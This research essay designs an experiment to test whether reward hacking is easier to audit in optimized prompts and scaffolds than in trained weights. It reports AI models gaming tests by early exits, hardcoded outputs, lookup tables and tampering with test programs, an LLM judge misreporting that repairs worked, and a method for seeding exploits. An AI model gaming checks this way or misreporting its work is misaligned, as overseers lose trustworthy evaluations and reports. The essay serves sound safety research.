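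The evaluator should have several loopholes, because with only one, the arm that looks worst could depend on which loophole was chosen. Wahi demonstrates this with an artificial system that has five possible outputs and a true reward of 0.31 before optimization. In one version, the evaluator overrates outputs that are rare at first. A flexible method, standing in for training, reaches a true reward of 0.40, and a restricted method, standing in for prompting, reaches 0.60. In the other version, the evaluator overrates the most common output, and the restricted method falls to 0.04. These are exact calculations on invented numbers, so they don't show how often either case arises in practice.

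Each arm also needs clean runs, in which the experimenters close the loopholes and optimize as before. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) does this for training. Its environment has 103 programming problems and can be exploited in two known ways, by exiting before any tests run or by hardcoding the expected outputs. A second version, with every loophole patched, produces models that have not learned to game. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent gaming during training, likewise uses a model trained in a non-hacking environment for comparison.

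These optimized but clean artifacts are better controls than the untouched base model and seed scaffold. Optimization can leave odd habits and untidy code whether or not there is anything to exploit. If every clean case were unoptimized, an auditor could score well just by detecting optimization.

A pilot should check that the base model learns to game at all. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to game programming problems very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalized to new exploits much more readily.

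The tasks also have to be hard enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. The model learned an exploit in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that, on Wordle and two puzzles, models that are not being trained also game more when the tasks are harder.

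### Planted exploits and found exploits

The experiment needs two sets of gaming cases. For the first, the experimenters plant the same exploit in every arm, as an instruction in a prompt, lines in a scaffold, or training examples for the weights. The method of planting could still affect the result, since *AuditBench* models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it.

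For the second set, the experimenters leave the loopholes open and keep whatever exploits the optimizers find. These cases are closer to what a developer would face, but prompt search and training might produce different exploits, and a difference in detection could then come from the exploits themselves.

Lyu and colleagues provide a way to steer training toward a chosen exploit. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Most of the seven judges they tried sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They predicted which of these the model would exploit first from its exposure:

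exposure = N × p × a

An exploit's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of answers the model writes per training step, p is the share of its answers that take the exploit's form before training, and a is the share of answers in that form that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. If 2% are lone brackets and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. If 1% are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 2.3. The model should exploit the bracket first, even though the judge accepts the words more often.

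Exploits appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The answer that the judge accepted most easily came first in only six of them. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one of the worthless answers and recorded a new prediction before training, and three of the four predictions were right.

Without seeding, only 19 of the base model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 kinds of exploit the researchers studied, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. They seeded the exploits by first fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Two exploits making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples were enough, and exposure predicted the first exploit in all six such runs.

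An experimenter could use this method to make the weights arm find an exploit that the prompt and scaffold searches had already found. Those searches would then also have to use the seeded model as their frozen model, so that all the arms share a base model. Seeding should be light, because Biddulph and Carroll found that an optimized prompt may not mention gaming that the model already does. It is also unclear whether exposure would predict what a prompt search finds, because the model that rewrites the prompt might infer an exploit from the feedback even if the frozen model had never produced it.

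### Matching on gaming rate and true performance

Auditors catch an artifact more easily when it games more often. An auditor who runs an artifact on 20 tasks has a 64% chance of seeing at least one case of gaming if it games 5% of the time, and a 99.9% chance if it games 30% of the time. If the arms have different gaming rates, a difference in detection could result from the difference in rates.

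Training can quickly pass the range that is useful for comparison. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of accepted answers that were exploits rose from 56.2% to 97.8% over 20 rounds of GRPO, while the share of all answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. An auditor would hardly need tools to see that something was wrong with the final model. Experimenters should therefore save checkpoints throughout training, keep every member of each archive, and match artifacts as follows.

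1. Run every checkpoint and archive member on the same tasks and measure its gaming rate and true performance.
2. Pair artifacts from different arms that have the same exploit and are within 5 points of each other on both measures.
3. Measure the pairs again on new tasks and drop those that no longer match.

The third step matters because the first measurements are noisy. On 200 tasks, a gaming rate of 30% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. With hundreds of artifacts to choose from, many of the closest pairs will look alike partly by chance.

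True performance is harder to measure than gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports a hack-free win rate, the share of games a model wins among those in which it did not cheat. Models cheat more on hard games, so the remaining games are easier than average and the rate overstates the performance of models that cheat often. Running every artifact on tasks with the loophole closed avoids this problem, but an artifact may waste attempts on an exploit that no longer works, which is a smaller problem.

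Matching can also fail when no optimized prompt reaches the reward that training does, as in two of Biddulph and Carroll's environments. Experimenters could then match only the strongest prompts with the weaker checkpoints, so the result would not apply to the strongest trained models. They should report how many artifacts they could not match.

### Equal budgets and unequal exploits

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, matched their methods only on the number of attempts. They built 72 simulated environments with written rules and a score, such as an airline's ticketing conditions and a reward for cheap travel. A language model proposed strategies for scoring well, and a simulator scored them. In 32 environments, the rules were real regulations with later amendments removed, so each amendment marked a loophole the model could rediscover.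 Another 20 had loopholes the researchers planted in realistic institutions, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes to invented worlds.

Every method had 60 attempts per environment. This is the percentage of known loopholes each one found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of attempts | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
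| Evolution of strategies | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations. It roughly tied with evolution on the realistic planted loopholes, and was well behind both evolution and a single batch of attempts on the fictional ones. If an experiment had used only one of these sets, its ranking of the methods would have depended on which set it used. Liu and colleagues also report that training reached a score 25 times as high as repeated prompting in one social media environment, but Wahi warns against reading this as a general measure of how much more specification gaming comes from training than from prompting.

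Now suppose auditors examined what each method had found in the real regulations. If an auditor has a 50% chance of noticing any one exploit, independently of the others, the chance of flagging an artifact is 50% with one exploit and 87.5% with three. Trained models might then seem easier to audit only because they contained more exploits. The exploits could also differ in kind. Liu and colleagues repeatedly added rules to close the most common loopholes, and the loopholes found by training survived much longer than those found by evolution.

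Matching removes such differences, but a developer may need to know about them. If training usually finds more exploits than a scaffold search does, a comparison of equally bad artifacts won't show it. Suppose 60 of 100 training runs produce gaming and auditors catch 70% of them, missing 18. If 40 of 100 scaffold searches produce gaming and auditors catch 60% of them, they miss 16. The auditors caught a larger share of the gaming in the weights but also missed more cases there. The experimenters should publish the unmatched figures alongside the matched ones.

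The evolution method in this study is also only a rough stand-in for prompt optimization, because it evolved the strategies themselves and left no reusable prompt to audit.

### Running the audit

The experimenters group auditors by experience, then randomly assign those in each group to cases, so that one arm does not get all the interpretability specialists. Half of the cases in every arm are clean, and the experimenters don't tell the auditors this proportion. It has to be the same across arms because Deshpande and colleagues found that the mix of clean and gaming records substantially changes detection. The verdicts must not influence any search or training, or the exploits could adapt to the auditors.

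Access increases in four steps, and the auditor records a verdict after each.

| Step | Prompt and scaffold arms | Weights arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Artifact only | The text, which auditors can run on their own inputs | The weights, which auditors can run on their own inputs and examine with interpretability tools |
| 2. Plus the evaluator | Tests, scoring code or judge's instructions | The same |
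| 3. Plus the runs | Logs and scores from the search | Sampled answers and rewards from training |
| 4. Plus the history | The lineage, back to the seed | Saved checkpoints and the original model |

Auditors can run the artifact from the first step, because they can learn little from weights without running them. To measure what reading alone contributes, some auditors in the text arms should read the prompt or scaffold without running it. At the fourth step, auditors can test ancestors or checkpoints to trace the exploit. An early guess may bias later verdicts, so another group should start with full access and the whole budget.

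Every auditor gets the same time and money, perhaps two hours and $50 per case. If a sparse autoencoder for the base model costs $2,000 to train and is used in 40 audits, it adds $50 to each, which is the whole budget. A developer who already has one would pay nothing for it, so the experimenters should report results both with and without preparation costs.

The auditor gives each case a suspicion rating and a yes-or-no flag, from which the experimenters calculate the detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC. AI auditors may need practice cases to set their threshold. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* notes that models often ignored instructions to keep their estimates closer to 50%.

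The auditor must also describe one exploit. A grader who does not know which arm the case came from compares that description with the verified exploit, so an auditor who suspects a harmless oddity does not get full credit.

Finally, the auditor proposes a repair, and the experimenters run it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows why a model's opinion of a repair is not enough. A language model wrote new tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench tasks. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the correct solution, 65 failed and so would have rejected honest work. Another model then judged whether tests blocked the exploits. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 31 were right. In one version of the procedure, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

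Auditors in any arm can propose a new test for the evaluator as a repair. The repair works if a correct solution passes the test and the exploit fails it. Repairs to the artifact itself are harder to compare across arms, because an auditor can delete lines from a scaffold in seconds but may have to retrain a model. The experimenters should measure both kinds of repair. For each repair to the artifact, they should report the resources it took, the remaining gaming rate and any loss of true performance.

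### How many cases the experiment needs

Suppose auditors detect 80% of gaming in scaffolds and 50% in weights. The usual formula for the number of gaming cases needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists. The two terms in the brackets are 1.32 and 0.54, so n = 1.86² / 0.30² ≈ 38.5, or 39 cases per arm. A more cautious version, which corrects for small samples, gives 45.

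With as many clean cases as gaming ones, three arms would need 234 audits, or 468 hours at two hours each. Even then, the false-alarm rates would be imprecise. If auditors flag four of 39 clean artifacts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 24%.

A smaller difference needs far more cases. Distinguishing 80% detection from 65% takes about 138 gaming cases per arm. An experiment with 39 per arm that finds no significant difference has not shown that the arms are equally easy to audit.

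These figures assume that every case is independent. When one auditor handles several cases, a good auditor will tend to succeed on most of them and a poor one to fail. To allow for this, the experimenters multiply the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of gaming cases per auditor and ρ measures how alike one auditor's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five cases per auditor and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and each arm needs 71 gaming cases.

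Repeated audits of the same artifact can also be correlated. Sheshadri and colleagues audited each of their 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. If the correlation ρ between runs on the same model were 0.5, those runs would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Repeating the audits makes the estimate for these particular models more precise, but the sample still contains only 56 models and 14 behaviours.

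Artifacts from the same search or training run are also related, because they often share an exploit. Ideally, each gaming case would come from a separate run, but training runs are expensive. Lyu and colleagues found exploits in 12 of their 21 seeded runs on hard problems. At that rate, an experimenter would need about 68 training runs to get 39 gaming cases, in addition to the clean runs.

### Other explanations for a difference

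Length could make one arm harder to audit for reasons unrelated to the exploit. An auditor can read a one-page prompt several times in two hours, but not a scaffold of many thousands of lines. To measure this effect, the experimenters could plant the same exploit in a short scaffold and a long one that does the same job. But they should not simply adjust for length in the main analysis, because if searches tend to produce long programs, the extra reading is part of the work of auditing them.

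Auditors also learn about the evaluator as they work. Someone who finds an early exit in a scaffold will look for one in the next trained model, so an auditor who audits all the code cases first would have an unfair advantage when auditing the weights. Each auditor should therefore see a given loophole only once. AI auditors may have been trained on descriptions of loopholes in public benchmarks, so at least some loopholes should be new.

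An AI auditor built on the same base model as the artifact may share its blind spots. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to assess the loopholes it had found through training, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was good at recognising exploits with obvious legal or ethical problems but did poorly on those that relied on ambiguous procedures. Liu and colleagues did not ask unrelated models to judge the same loopholes, so the loopholes may simply have been hard to recognise. Using human auditors and models from at least two other families would help to distinguish shared blind spots from hard loopholes. The model that rewrites the scaffold in a search should not also audit it, unless the experimenters want to test self-review.

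Some exploits can arise in only one arm. A scaffold can answer from a table without calling the model, and training alone cannot produce this behavior. Training might teach the model a style that a judge overrates but nobody can describe in a prompt. Wahi also notes that a prompt can state an exploit that training never discovers.

The main comparison should therefore include only exploits that every arm can express, such as hardcoding an answer or exiting early. Experimenters should report the others separately, because leaving them out could favour either side. If auditors miss the style that training discovers, the shared exploits make weights look easier to audit than they are. Leaving out a scaffold exploit that spreads over several files would have the opposite effect. Where the cause is uncertain, the swap test can show whether the gaming comes from the selected text or from the frozen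 model.

### Results to define before the experiment

Experimenters should choose the main comparison in advance, because it is too easy to find some measure on which readable text did better. A sensible choice is how often auditors who have completed all four steps both flag a case and name the exploit, using exploits that the optimizers found themselves. This is close to the position of a developer with full access to an optimization run. Experimenters also need to decide how large an advantage would matter. With a threshold of 15 percentage points, they could commit to the following interpretations.

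| Result for text compared with weights | Reading |
|---|---|
| At least 15 points better, with the 95% interval above zero and no more false alarms | Supports the claim |
| Better for prompts but not scaffolds, for planted exploits only, or only until auditors see the runs | Limits the claim to those conditions |
| The whole 95% interval is below 15 points | Rules out an advantage large enough to matter |
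| The interval includes both zero and 15 points | Undecided |

Ruling out a useful advantage takes a large experiment. If the true rate were 65% in both arms, the experimenters would need about 159 gaming cases per arm for an 80% chance that the interval stayed below 15 points. A first experiment with 39 cases could support the claim if the advantage is large, but probably could not refute it.

The interval could also lie between 1 and 14 points. Text would then be easier to audit, but by less than the experimenters had said would matter. Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents them from calling this a success or a failure depending on what they hoped to find.

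### Environments that could be used

*Countdown-Code* would suit an inexpensive pilot. Its agents can either solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the test program. The environment scores passing the tests separately from correct mathematics, so experimenters would have both measures they need for matching. They could close the loophole by making the test program read-only. But test tampering is easy to spot, so a pilot that included only this exploit might make code seem easier to audit than it usually is.

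*Shallow Beliefs* trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in an environment that already has open and patched versions. The open version uses incorrect tests, so it would need some honestly solvable problems to measure true performance. It would also need a system prompt without hints about the exploits. Otherwise, a prompt search would start with those hints in its seed, and an auditor could find them before the search had changed anything.

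Hack-verifiable environments let experimenters add the same kind of loophole to many tasks and log every use of it. The choice of loophole affects whether the experiment produces enough gaming. Across 12 models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the average gaming rate was 34.8% when the game's code had a bug and 12.7% when a solution file was hidden in a folder. Roth and colleagues extended the approach to programming tasks in a terminal, which are closer to the tasks that scaffold searches work on. EleutherAI has been developing djinn, a library of coding problems with exploits.

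The loopholes in Rajan's 2026 audit are more natural because they come from mistakes in existing test suites. A language model attacked 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a recently repaired benchmark, and found exploits in 23. One program answered 16 tested queries from a lookup table. Another was supposed to add a security option but rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan supplies an extra test that the correct solution passes and the exploit fails. The original tests could serve as the open version and the extended tests as the closed one.

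Twenty-three tasks might be enough for a prompt search but are few for training. The audit also covers SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs that other researchers used to train a model. Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes that passed their tests, and wrote verified tests that block 290 of them. In both audits, language models rather than people labelled which fixes were wrong, so the experimenters would need to check a sample of the labels.

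They should also expect the optimizers to find exploits that Rajan's attackers did not. On 49 tasks from the older SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%. Not every suspicious pass is gaming. When Rajan withheld the correct solution from Sonnet 5.5 and asked it for wrong programs that would pass, 31% of the passing programs matched the correct solution.

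Rajan lists other environments in which gaming is known by construction, including ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding. Whichever environment the experimenters choose, they would have to build the prompt and scaffold arms around the same tasks and confirm that each arm can find at least one exploit that training also finds.
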